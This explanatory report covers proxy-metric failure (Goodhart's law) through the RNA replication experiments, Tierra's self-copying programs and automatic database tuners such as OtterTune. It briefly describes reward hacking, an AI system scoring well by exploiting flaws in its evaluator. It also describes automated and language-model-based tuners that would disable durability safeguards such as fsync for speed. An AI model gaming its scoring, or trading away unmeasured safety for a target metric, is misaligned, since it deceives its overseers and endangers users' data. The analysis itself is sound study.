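# Why optimising for a single proxy metric causes harmful side effects: cases from software tuning and game design

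## Proxy metrics and how they come apart from goals

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the goal it stands for. The goal is whatever the designer or user wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. For example, software developers count open bugs because they want reliable programs, and they run benchmarks (standard timed tests) because they want programs that are fast in use. Optimising a proxy works up to a point, after which the proxy can keep improving while the goal stalls or gets worse, and properties that nobody was measuring can be lost.

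Suppose the owner of an online shop wants its web page to feel fast to visitors. That feeling can't be measured directly, so the developers use a speed score. A testing tool loads the page on a standard computer, times how soon the text and pictures appear, and converts the timings into a number from 0 to 100. The developers compress the pictures and delete unused code, which raises the score from 40 to 70, and visitors do find the page faster. Then the developers delay loading the code behind the buttons until after the tool has finished timing. The score rises to 95 and the page appears almost at once, but the "buy" button doesn't work for the first two seconds.

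The shop also needs sharp product pictures and a page that blind customers can use with screen-reading software, but the score measures neither. A secondary objective is a property that matters but is missing from the proxy, and a side effect is any change in a secondary objective caused by optimising the proxy. Side effects can be welcome, as when smaller pictures save visitors money on mobile data, but people mostly write about the harmful ones, such as pictures too blurred to show the stitching on a coat.

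The harm from optimising a proxy depends largely on optimisation pressure, which is how hard people or programs push to raise it. A program that tries ten thousand page layouts overnight applies far more pressure than a developer who tries three changes in an afternoon. A yearly bonus that depends on the score also applies a lot. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy past the point where doing so stops improving the goal. For the shop, that point was somewhere between 70 and 95.

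Developers who foresee the danger can rule out some changes in advance. They might maximise the speed score on condition that the share of visitors who complete a purchase stays above 3 per cent. The purchase share is then a guardrail metric, which must not fall below a set level but is not itself maximised. Or they might forbid any change that removes the text descriptions of pictures. A rule like this, which excludes some options however well they score, is a constraint.

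### Why designers use proxies at all

Often the goal can't be measured directly. In *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, the software writer Hillel Wayne gives the example of reliability, for which the number of open bugs in a tracker can serve as a proxy. Fewer open bugs roughly means more reliability, but Wayne has seen developers fix bugs in ways that made the system less reliable without adding any entries to the tracker.

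People also use proxies because they are easier and faster to measure than the goal. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs, and people often give in to the temptation to measure what is easy. Fast measurement is also useful, and Manheim lists immediacy among the things a good metric needs, because people learn from feedback that arrives while they can still act on it. Asking a few hundred visitors whether a page feels fast takes weeks, while the testing tool takes seconds. An automated search needs speed even more, because it compares thousands of candidates and needs a number for each one. Manheim also credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and schooling.

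Sometimes the problem is the goal itself. "Feels fast" may mean one thing to the marketing department, which thinks of first-time visitors on old phones, and another to the warehouse staff, who keep the same page open all day. If the people choosing the metric never resolve such disagreements, they have no single goal for a proxy to track. Manheim notes that the best-known writers on the subject almost entirely ignored this problem and assumed a coherent goal.

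InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* separates measurement meant to inform from measurement meant to motivate. Informational measurement is most accurate when people behave as though nobody were measuring them, while motivational measurement is meant to change what they do. The shop's speed score was informational while the developers only glanced at it. Tying a bonus to the score makes it motivational too, and the resulting changes in the developers' behaviour make it less accurate as information.

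### Where the idea comes from

An early statement of the problem, though not the first, is V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* cites a study of Soviet business administration published in the same journal earlier that year, and related work from 1940 and 1952. James R. Martin, an accounting professor who summarised Ridgway's paper, lists several of its workplace cases. A public employment office judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they held quick interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. Law-enforcement investigators with a quota of eight cases a month turned to easy cases near the end of the month, while more urgent ones waited. Production managers trying to set monthly records neglected repairs and maintenance.

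Ridgway called quantitative measures "undoubtedly useful" but warned that indiscriminate use may lead to "side effects and reactions outweighing the benefits", as quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*. According to Psych Safety, he also observed that even when managers introduce a measure purely for information, staff are likely to read it as a definition of what matters in the job, so a manager can create a target without meaning to.

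The best-known name for this problem, Goodhart's law, comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England who was working on a narrower one. Around 1970, Goodhart and colleagues estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalled that lending and broad money (roughly, cash plus all bank deposits) rose sharply in 1972 and 1973, and that the equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not preferred, remained stable. He noticed that in most developed countries, the worst breakdown came in whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

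Goodhart made this point as a joke in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes this as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he mentions the oil shock and property boom of those years as reasons to expect some decline in the relationship anyway. His account of the British case explains the change without anyone cheating. The new rules encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates, people responded, and the old equation no longer described the banking system.

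The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea in the 1970s, arguably before Goodhart, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Under Campbell's law, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. His example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes solved) shows both effects. Officers under pressure failed to record complaints they could not solve, which corrupted the indicator. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, which distorted the justice process.

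The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the inspection of British universities that drew on Keith Hoskin's work, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier than Goodhart's original, but also stronger. It omits his "tend to" and any mention of pressure, which suggests that a measure goes bad as soon as somebody aims at it. The shop's speed score, however, was a good target up to 70. From here on, this report uses the term more carefully, to mean that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

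Ridgway worried about misdirected effort, Goodhart about predictions that stop working, Campbell about corruption, and Strathern about a culture of inspection that she thought endangered the institutions being inspected. People in the technology industry tend to cite Goodhart for all four concerns. The note *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different* repeats Cat Hicks's remark that they usually mean Campbell.

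### Four ways a proxy fails

None of this explains the mechanism, and there turns out to be more than one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four.

Regressional failure comes from selecting for noise. Suppose the shop's developers build 200 versions of the page, time each one once, and keep the version with the best score, a 93. When they test it again it scores 88, because the first score was partly due to the design and partly due to a network that happened to be quiet. Anything else that separates the proxy from the goal can have the same effect, and choosing the top scorer always selects for some of it. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill but the few best players are unlikely to be the very tallest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact metric. In their simple model it is also mild, because the winner is worse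 than its score suggests but still better on average than a version picked at random.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Suppose that among ordinary shop pages, between one and five megabytes in size, the smaller ones feel faster. A developer who uses size as the proxy gets the page down to twenty kilobytes by removing everything except a row of links, each of which fetches one picture when clicked. Shoppers now have to wait for each picture they want to see. The rule that smaller pages feel faster may always have been a simplification, good enough for ordinary pages. Or it may have been right for those pages while a different rule governs the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads correctly up to the speed it was designed for and too low beyond that. Manheim and Garrabrant count both cases as extremal.

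Causal failure happens when someone tries to reach a goal by changing something that correlates with it but does not cause it. Suppose a company finds that users who upload a profile picture keep using its app for longer, so it makes the picture compulsory. People leave at the same rate as before, because enthusiasm had led the early users both to upload pictures and to stay. Such a change can also do harm. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for the number of questions, which leads students to ask questions that disrupt the lesson. Causal failure can happen even without a mistake about causes. A planner may understand wind perfectly and still find that the first hundred windmills have slowed the wind that the plan for the next hundred relied on.

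In the adversarial case, someone with their own aims exploits the metric. For example, an online marketplace ranks sellers by the share of parcels that arrive on time, and a seller starts marking parcels "delivered" as they leave the warehouse. The seller may already have wanted a high rank, or the marketplace may have created the motive by paying a bonus for punctuality. Manheim and Garrabrant call creating the motive a cobra effect, after a supposed incident in which colonial officials paid for dead cobras and people began farming them.

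The four kinds of failure often occur together, and it can be hard to tell which one is at work. The shop's frozen "buy" button could be extremal or adversarial, depending on what the developers knew, and the code would be the same either way. The failure is extremal if they believed that a page that appears sooner is a faster page, and so pushed the score out of the range where pages that appeared sooner were also usable sooner. It is adversarial if they knew about the two-second freeze and wanted the bonus. Reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, is ambiguous in the same way. It can be described as a search that reached unusual cases where the score no longer tracks the task, or as an agent exploiting its evaluator.

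Wayne makes a simpler distinction between a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which people game the metric, and a strong version, in which even honest pursuit of the metric harms the goal if taken far enough. Wayne thinks the strong version is true and inescapable, which seems to me a stronger conclusion than the evidence offered supports.

 

Manheim and Garrabrant show that a gap between proxy and goal is unavoidable among the top scorers, but that gap is not necessarily harmful. Wayne's main example is the peacock's tail, a signal of fitness that sexual selection supposedly exaggerated at the expense of fitness, though Wayne acknowledges in a footnote that biologists still disagree about the tail's function.

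### Three outcomes

When people say that a metric "failed", they may mean any of three things.

The metric may stop being informative. If every online shop learns to score 100, the score no longer separates fast pages from slow ones, even though all the pages may be faster than before. Strathern's sentence describes this outcome, and Manheim and Garrabrant likewise define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. This harms people who relied on the score to choose between pages, but it may not harm visitors.

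The goal may stop improving while the proxy metric keeps rising. For example, a website's score might go from 80 to 90 without visitors noticing any difference. The owner has then wasted effort and may gain false confidence from the higher score.

Optimising a proxy can also worsen the goal itself or a secondary objective. The frozen button harms the goal, since a page that ignores clicks feels slow. The blurred coat harms a secondary objective, picture quality. Even a tool that measured exactly how fast the page felt to every visitor would not measure picture quality, so developers who pushed hard enough on its score would still have reason to blur the pictures. A better proxy for the goal therefore solves only part of the problem.

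The older examples differ in what went wrong. Ridgway's production managers achieved record output but harmed a secondary objective, maintenance. The employment interviewers failed at the goal itself, though without the number of placements from before the office began counting interviews, it is unclear whether they did worse than before or merely no better. Goodhart's equation lost its predictive value, although he records that broad money did surge before inflation, which persuaded most British monetarists that broad money was the right thing to watch after all.

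A proxy score can rise whether visitors are delighted, indifferent or stuck on a button that doesn't work, so finding out whether the goal has improved requires measuring it separately. Detecting a side effect also requires measuring the secondary objective before and after optimising the proxy.

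## RNA selected only for replication speed

In 1967, biologists at the University of Illinois experimented on Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They put this RNA in a test tube and selected it only for how fast it multiplied, while also checking whether it could still produce viruses. The RNA lost that ability within the first five rounds of selection, but its replication speed kept rising for dozens more.

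To multiply, the viral RNA needs an enzyme called a replicase, which reads a strand and builds a new one from four chemical building blocks (nucleotides). The RNA carries a gene for part of this enzyme and genes for the virus's protein coat. In the test-tube experiment described in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, however, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) supplied the enzyme and the nucleotides ready-made. They wanted to know what would happen to the molecules if "the only demand made on them is the Biblical injunction, multiply", and they had to do so as fast as possible.

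### Seventy-four transfers

The team mixed a little viral RNA with replicase and building blocks, kept the tube at 35°C for 20 minutes, and then moved 8 per cent of the liquid into a new tube with fresh supplies. They did this 74 times. The 8 per cent was a random sample, so the strands that had made the most copies by then were the most likely to be in it. A type of RNA had to multiply 12.5-fold in each tube to maintain its numbers. One that multiplied only fivefold would be down to about 1 per cent of its starting level after five transfers.

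As the RNA replicated faster, the team shortened the incubation to maintain the selection pressure. The first 13 tubes had 20 minutes each. Later tubes had 15, then 10, then 7, and finally 5 from the 53rd transfer onwards.

Infectious RNA, which could still make bacteria produce complete viruses, disappeared between the fourth and fifth transfers, when the incubation time was still 20 minutes. The first dramatic rise in the speed of synthesis came between the eighth and ninth transfers. By the ninth, the replicase was no longer producing any strands of the original length. The strands kept getting shorter in steps, and by the 74th transfer they had lost 83 per cent of the original genome.

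Mills and colleagues then compared the final RNA with the original. The original took about 6 minutes to reach a steady rate of synthesis, and the final version took 1.5. Once steady, the final version produced 2.6 times as much RNA per minute. Because each strand was now only 17 per cent as long, this meant about 15 times as many new molecules per minute (2.6 divided by 0.17). Shortening alone would account for a factor of about six, so the team took the size of the total gain as a sign that the RNA had also come to work better with the enzyme.

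Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, describe a later variant that replicated even faster than the 1967 strand. To get a measurable amount of new RNA in 15 minutes, they had to start with over 300 times as much of the 1967 strand as of the later variant.

RNA copied in test tubes does not always lose its function this quickly. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, Spiegelman's laboratory carried Qβ RNA through fifteen transfers in 1965, and it still produced viruses as well as natural RNA did. In 1967 the team timed the transfers to favour the first strands completed. The contrast suggests that optimisation pressure caused the loss of function, though nobody designed the two runs as a comparison.

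Popular accounts disagree on the length of the final strand, often called Spiegelman's Monster. NCCR RNA & Disease's *Spiegelman's Monster* reports that it shrank from 4,500 nucleotides to 220, and others say 218. The 1967 paper reports 17 per cent of the original length, and Levisohn and Spiegelman put the same variant at 550 nucleotides out of an original 3,600. Qβ replicase also copies other small RNAs of about 220 nucleotides, so the popular figure may belong to one of those.

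### Why the genes disappeared

The replicase finishes a short strand sooner than a long one, so a strand that accidentally lost a section left more descendants than its full-length neighbours, provided the enzyme could still recognise and copy it. In nature, the virus needs its genes for the enzyme that copies it and the coat that carries it between bacteria. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there were no bacteria to infect, so those genes only added to the copying time. The RNA still had to keep the sequences the enzyme needs, because random fragments of it cannot complete the copying process.

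Economists have a general model in which workers move effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. The same kind of loss happened here, but without any motive. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure, the extremal one fits best. Rapid multiplication is good evidence of working genes among viruses in the wild, but the test tube was outside the range of conditions where that holds.

Mills and colleagues expected the RNA to shrink and were pleased when it did, so the experiment was not a failure. They wanted a small molecule for studying copying, and they thought that a strand that occupied the replicase without producing viruses might help block infections. In the review *Protein engineering*, Chang C. Liu treats the experiment as a forerunner of using evolution as an engineering tool. It is good evidence that selection for one property can quickly destroy another, but nobody was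 misled by the metric. A company that wanted infectious RNA, but judged each batch only by how much RNA it made per minute, would have had RNA that was no longer infectious by the fifth tube.

Unrewarded properties don't always get worse. Levisohn and Spiegelman kept selecting for speed but made one of the four building blocks scarce. They obtained a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier fast variant that was no longer than the new one. The new variant also grew 31 to 64 per cent faster when any one of the other three building blocks was scarce, although the selection had limited only the first. They suspected that the change affected how the enzyme handled all four. In another run they selected for resistance to a chemical that slows copying. The resistant strand grew twice as fast as its parent when the chemical was present and exactly as fast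 when it was absent. A secondary objective can therefore improve along with the proxy if the two share a mechanism, and it need not suffer if preserving it doesn't reduce the proxy. Keeping the virus-making genes did slow replication, because they took time to copy.

### Tierra, a world of self-copying programs

Computer programs can lose functions in much the same way. The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the first program, which Ray wrote by hand in 80 instructions and placed in a memory with room for 60,000. The program located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Tierra gave each program turns on the processor, introduced random errors, and deleted programs once the memory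 was 80 per cent full, starting mostly with the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray did not score the programs, but the ones that copied themselves fastest became common.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One arose when a single flipped bit turned the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring had no copying routine. But programs in Tierra could run, though not overwrite, each other's code. The short offspring could use a neighbour's copying routine, much as the RNA used the replicase supplied to it, and it multiplied faster than the neighbour because it had less to copy. Once full-length programs became scarce, most of the parasites had no copying routine within reach and died out, and the full-length programs recovered.

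More types followed, and they did not simply get shorter.

| Length in instructions | What the program did |
|---|---|
| 80 | Ray's original, which copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite that used a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resisted the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that got round this resistance |
| 80 | "Hyper-parasite" that diverted parasites into copying it instead |
| 61 | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
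| 27 | Cheater that exploited groups of 61-instruction programs |

How far programs shrank depended on how Ray allocated processor time. If every program got turns of the same length, short programs had the advantage. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that in runs favouring small size, the smallest program reached 22 instructions, while other runs got stuck at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction program needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the original, which makes it 5.75 times as efficient. Unlike the parasite, it kept the ability to copy itself. Of the original 80 instructions, 48 only marked places in the code, which left plenty of room to economise.

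When Ray instead made each program's turn proportional to its length, removing the advantage of being short, programs stayed at around 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800. In one run that favoured large programs, they grew past 23,000 instructions. A program can also get faster by becoming more complicated. After one very long run, Ray found a program whose copying loop copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, so it spent less time checking and jumping back.

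Parasites also had the welcome side effect of preserving diversity. Ray ran 20 sizes of self-copying program together with mutation switched off, and only eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 remained, including the parasite.

### Droplets that make the gene count

An experimenter who wants fast-copying RNA that keeps its replicase gene can test each batch and discard those without the gene. Norikazu Ichihashi, Tetsuya Yomo and their colleagues in Japan instead stopped supplying the replicase. They used an RNA of about 2,000 nucleotides that carries the gene for the enzyme's main part, and placed it in a solution of bacterial components that can make proteins from genes. If every strand lost the gene, all copying would stop.

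That is not enough to protect the gene, because a strand that loses it can still be copied by enzyme made from other strands. These strands arise by accident and are only about 220 nucleotides long, so the enzyme copies them much faster. The researchers call them parasites, as Ray did, and call the strands with the gene hosts.

In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues ran the same reaction in an ordinary test tube and in water droplets in oil, each about two thousandths of a millimetre across. Every five hours they diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh solution. Parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours in both versions and reached about 100 times the concentration of the hosts. In the test tube, both kinds then dwindled until the team could no longer detect them, and neither reappeared in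 five more rounds. In the droplets, both also dwindled but then recovered, and their numbers kept rising and falling.

The droplets work by keeping the enzyme near the strand that encodes it. A host alone in a droplet has the enzyme to itself, and a parasite alone cannot multiply because it has no enzyme. After each round, the researchers stirred the droplets so that they merged and split, which spread the hosts into new ones. The droplets protect hosts best when parasites are fairly rare. Bansho and colleagues considered a point in the cycle with an average of one parasite for every four droplets. If parasites are distributed at random, a given host then has an e<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 78 per cent, chance of being in a droplet without parasites. With ten times as many parasites, the chance falls to 8 per cent.

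Bansho and colleagues ran the same RNA in the same solution with and without droplets, which tests the remedy better than a comparison with the 1967 experiment would. Some strands still lost the gene in the droplets, but they no longer drove the rest to extinction. Droplets would protect only functions that help RNA multiply inside them, so a gene for a virus coat would presumably still be a burden, as it was in Spiegelman's tubes.

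The hosts also evolved, and after 43 rounds they encoded a more selective replicase. When Bansho and colleagues purified this enzyme and gave it equal amounts of host and parasite RNA, it copied the hosts but produced no detectable parasites, whereas the original enzyme mostly copied parasites.

Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, extended the same run to 120 rounds, or 600 hours. Longer parasites appeared, at about 1,070 and 510 nucleotides. Furubayashi and colleagues think the extra length included part of a site that the more selective enzyme recognised. They then tested hosts and parasites in pairs. The original host multiplied less than twofold in three hours alongside an early parasite, which multiplied about 200-fold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same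 parasite and almost completely suppressed it. A parasite from round 99 could multiply about 20-fold alongside that host, but a host from round 115 suppressed this parasite in turn, so success under these conditions no longer depended only on being shorter.

By round 240, after 1,200 hours, the population had five lineages, three of hosts and two of parasites. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) found that the five had coexisted fairly steadily for about the last 50 rounds. The enzyme from one host lineage could copy all five. The team started two more runs from the round-76 mixture, and these also produced several coexisting lineages, though with different mutations. But when the team started again with one strand from each of the five lineages, one of the hosts soon disappeared, while the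 other four strands lasted all 22 rounds of the test.

The RNA fared much worse in the group's latest experiment, losing diversity and, in the later stages, frequently dying out. For *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, Yukawa and colleagues (2026) used an automated reactor that diluted the droplets more often, and ran it for 5,000 hours, or about 1,600 generations. In the preprint's abstract, they attribute the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time that RNA had to copy itself between dilutions, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and the dominance of hosts that had become worse at replicating.

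AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), an account of the published version, puts more emphasis on mixing. In the earlier experiments, the researchers moved a fifth of the mixture to a fresh supply every five hours, whereas the reactor circulated and stirred it continuously. The more frequent mixing suppressed the hosts, and once they were scarce, harmful mutations may have built up in them by chance. The effects of dilution and mixing are hard to separate because the reactor increased both. Either way, droplets alone were not enough to sustain the hosts. If droplets merge and split often enough, their contents even out, and a host benefits little more from its own enzyme than it would in an open test tube.

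## Automatic database tuning that would trade away data safety

A program that tunes a database for speed alone will tend to switch off the database's protection against power cuts. This protection slows the database in every speed test and is useful only in conditions that the tests leave out. The virus in Spiegelman's test tube lost genes for much the same reason.

PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle are database systems, programs that store an organisation's records and answer queries about them. Each has hundreds of configuration settings. Some set the amount of a resource, such as the memory for recently used records. Others set a policy, such as whether to wait for each change to be written to disk. Good values depend on the hardware and the workload, the mix of queries that applications send. The defaults can be very poor. *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine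 Learning* (Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues, 2017) reports that MySQL's defaults in 2016 were set for a machine with only 160 megabytes of memory. Administrators who tune by hand usually change one setting, rerun a test and repeat. This is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it.

### What it takes to save a change

When a customer pays a bill, the bank's database takes money from one account and adds it to another. A group of changes that must happen together or not at all is called a transaction. The database commits a transaction when it confirms to the application that the changes are permanent, and durability is the guarantee that committed transactions survive a crash.

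Durability takes time because the database must wait for data to reach the disk. The operating system normally holds written data in memory and saves it to disk later, possibly in a different order. PostgreSQL therefore records each change in a log, then flushes the log to disk by calling fsync, an operating-system function that returns only when the data is on the disk. By default, PostgreSQL confirms a commit only after this flush, so after a power cut it can replay the log and restore every committed change.

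Skipping the flush saves the time a transaction would spend waiting for a write to storage. Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, measured an average write time of about 8.3 milliseconds on the shared storage of the French bank Société Générale. A client that waits for one such write per transaction can commit at most about 120 transactions a second (1,000 divided by 8.3), however fast the processor is. The saving is smaller if many clients share a flush or if the storage has a battery-backed cache. PostgreSQL's developers give no general figure, writing only in *Non-Durable Settings* that the database can run "much faster" without durability.

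The damage depends on which setting an administrator relaxes. With PostgreSQL's fsync setting off, the database discards old log entries, assuming the changes they describe are on disk when they may not be. After a power cut, the data files can contain changes that no surviving log entry describes. *All your GUCs in a row*, a series on PostgreSQL's settings, describes the result as "a directory of files that is no longer a valid database".

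Turning off synchronous_commit is much less risky than turning off fsync. The database then confirms each commit slightly before flushing the log, so a crash can lose the last few transactions but leaves the rest intact. PostgreSQL's developers recommend this for noncritical transactions because it can provide much of the speed gained by turning off fsync, without the risk of corruption. They consider turning off fsync safe in some cases, such as loading a new database from a backup file, because the administrator can start again after a crash. They warn that high-quality hardware alone does not justify turning it off.

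### How OtterTune would learn to skip the flush

Dana Van Aken and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built OtterTune and later offered it as a commercial service. The administrator first chooses one target metric. In many of the 2017 experiments, this was the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 per cent of transactions finish. OtterTune runs the workload for five minutes, records the target metric and the database's internal counters, and finds the workload from its past sessions that behaved most similarly. It then fits a statistical model to the old and new results. The model predicts the latency for any untried combination of settings and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. OtterTune installs the combination with the greatest expected improvement and runs the workload again. This combination may be a small variation on the best one so far or come from a range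 of settings with little data.

This works well. In under an hour, OtterTune produced configurations that came within 94 per cent of those made by expert administrators.

But the tuning loop can't account for a harm that never appears in its data. The team ran over 30,000 trials per database system to give OtterTune initial data. If each trial lasted five minutes, that is 104 days of testing. On a machine that loses power once every two years on average, there is about an 87 per cent chance that no power cut would occur in that time. Even if one did, the latency measurements wouldn't show how many transactions were lost.

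Tuners fairly often crash the database program, for example by assigning too much memory, but these crashes would not reveal the problem either. When only the database program crashes with fsync off, the operating system still holds the unwritten data and writes it out afterwards. PostgreSQL's developers explain that the risk comes from an abrupt crash of the operating system.

The speed gain is real, so a more accurate speed test would not prevent the harm. As with the online shop's blurred pictures, the harm is to a secondary objective, in this case data safety.

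### Forbidden settings and permitted ranges

Van Aken (2021), in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, writes that tuning algorithms will learn that the database runs faster without disk writes at commit. They cannot judge whether the risk matters, because data loss is "an external cost" that they cannot measure. Van Aken concludes that a human has to make the judgement, so OtterTune is not allowed to change such settings. The post reports no run in which the algorithms turned off disk writes, but a working optimiser probably would if this made the database faster and data loss was not measured.

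Van Aken gives four examples of forbidden settings:

| Setting | What it does | Risk if relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| fsync (PostgreSQL) | Forces data onto the disk when recovery depends on it | Unrecoverable corruption |
| full_page_writes (PostgreSQL) | Saves a copy of a whole page of data in the log when the page first changes after a checkpoint | Corruption, possibly unnoticed |
| Doublewrite buffer (MySQL) | Writes each page to a spare area before writing it to its proper place | No good copy of a half-written page |
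| Commit flushing (MySQL) | Flushes the log at every commit | Loss of recent transactions |

A checkpoint is a point by which the database has written all earlier changes to disk. The two middle settings protect against half-written pages. PostgreSQL stores data in 8-kilobyte pages. According to training material from Postgres Pro, the hardware typically writes smaller blocks, so a power cut can leave a page part old and part new. Ordinary log entries can't repair such a page because they describe changes to an intact one. PostgreSQL instead restores the page from the copy in its log, and MySQL uses the copy in its doublewrite buffer.

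*innodb-flush-log-at-trx-commit* describes several levels of commit flushing in MariaDB, a database system that shares this setting with MySQL. At level 1, the database flushes the log at every commit. At level 2, it writes the log at every commit but flushes it only once a second, so a power cut can lose transactions but a crash of the database program can't. At level 0, it writes and flushes the log only once a second, so either event can lose transactions.

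OtterTune also limits the values it may try. It calculates the ranges for memory settings from the hardware, since a database that tries to allocate more memory than the machine has can crash. Many timeouts are also safe to tune only within certain limits. Ranges don't protect against unsafe choices for a switch like fsync, because "off" is a valid value. Users can edit both the ranges and which settings are tuned, which makes sense because someone with a disposable test database may want fsync off.

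The forbidden list is a constraint that people have to write. In the 2017 paper, the team gave administrators a ready-made list they could add to, and left automatic detection of data-loss risks out of scope.

### The trial at Société Générale

The field study at Société Générale suggests that forbidding risky settings does not give up much speed. In 2020, Van Aken and colleagues tested OtterTune on copies of an Oracle database that the bank used to track IT problems among its roughly 140,000 employees. The bank's administrators had already tuned the database. Each test replayed ten minutes of real traffic, about 230,000 queries, and the target metric was DB Time, the total time the database spends serving requests. One tuning session ran 150 tests over three to five days.

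The best configuration improved DB Time by 45 per cent over the bank's own settings. Measurements from the same machine with the same settings could vary as much as fourfold over six months, so the team ran each final configuration nine times, spread over three virtual machines, and compared it with the bank's settings in the same period. When the team examined why some configurations did better than others, three settings stood out, none of them related to durability. Two controlled the sizes of memory caches, and the third chose which version of Oracle's query-planning features to use.

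The target metric did mislead the tuner about some slow configurations. The team stopped any test that ran longer than 45 minutes. DB Time adds up as the database works, so stopping a test early produced a falsely low total and made some of the slowest configurations look fast. The team corrected for this by scaling the total according to the share of transactions completed. If a configuration crashed the database, they recorded a result twice as bad as the worst one seen. They could make these corrections because an unfinished test is easy to notice, whereas a test with flushing turned off finishes normally and quickly.

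Researchers had previously evaluated such tuners on artificial benchmarks. The most complex was TPC-C, which dates from the early 1990s and simulates an order-processing business. On TPC-C, MySQL 8.0 handled 80 transactions a second with its default settings. It handled 1,062 after the team changed only two settings, the sizes of the memory cache and the log file, to the values the documentation recommends. OtterTune tuned ten settings, and its configurations reached 1,111 and 1,136. Across several versions of MySQL and PostgreSQL, changing the two settings gave 75 to 95 per cent of the machine-tuned performance.

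TPC-C is also a poor stand-in for the bank's workload. It has nine tables, while the bank's database had 453 that contained data. Large objects took up more than half of the bank's database, and Oracle has specific settings for these. When the team trained the algorithms on TPC-C and then gave them 20 tests on the bank's workload, the best improvement was 23 per cent, and none of the algorithms changed the two cache sizes that had mattered so much. About 46 per cent of TPC-C's queries write data, compared with 10 per cent at the bank, so the benchmark would probably exaggerate how much a service like the bank's could gain by skipping flushes.

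### Tuners built on language models

Many recent tuners use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read documentation and propose settings. The designers of these tuners mostly describe safety in terms of performance, even though database manuals warn plainly about turning off fsync. *Automatic Database Knob Tuning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhou and Li, defines a safe method as one that avoids settings that make performance worse. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) describes tuning as high-stakes, but the stakes it lists are throughput (work done per second), latency and competition for resources.

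PerfEvolve, a tool that supplies language-model tuners with measured knowledge about PostgreSQL, defines safety in a similar way. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a range of values safe if no value in it crashed the database or cut throughput by more than half. The ranges served their intended purpose. An existing tuner had wasted 19 to 32 per cent of its trials on configurations that crashed or ran very badly, and with these ranges it wasted none. But turning off fsync would pass the same test. *MCTuner* (2025) instead collects recommended ranges from official manuals, web pages and a language model, giving priority to the manuals. That could bring in a warning about durability, provided the tuner keeps it along with the range.

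*AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to OtterTune's approach. It lets a language model change nearly every setting except those that are unavailable, outdated or "explicitly unsafe", and a separate checker with fixed rules rejects changes known to be dangerous. Yet it also lists MySQL's commit-flushing setting, which Van Aken forbids, as one the model may adjust when flushing slows the database down.

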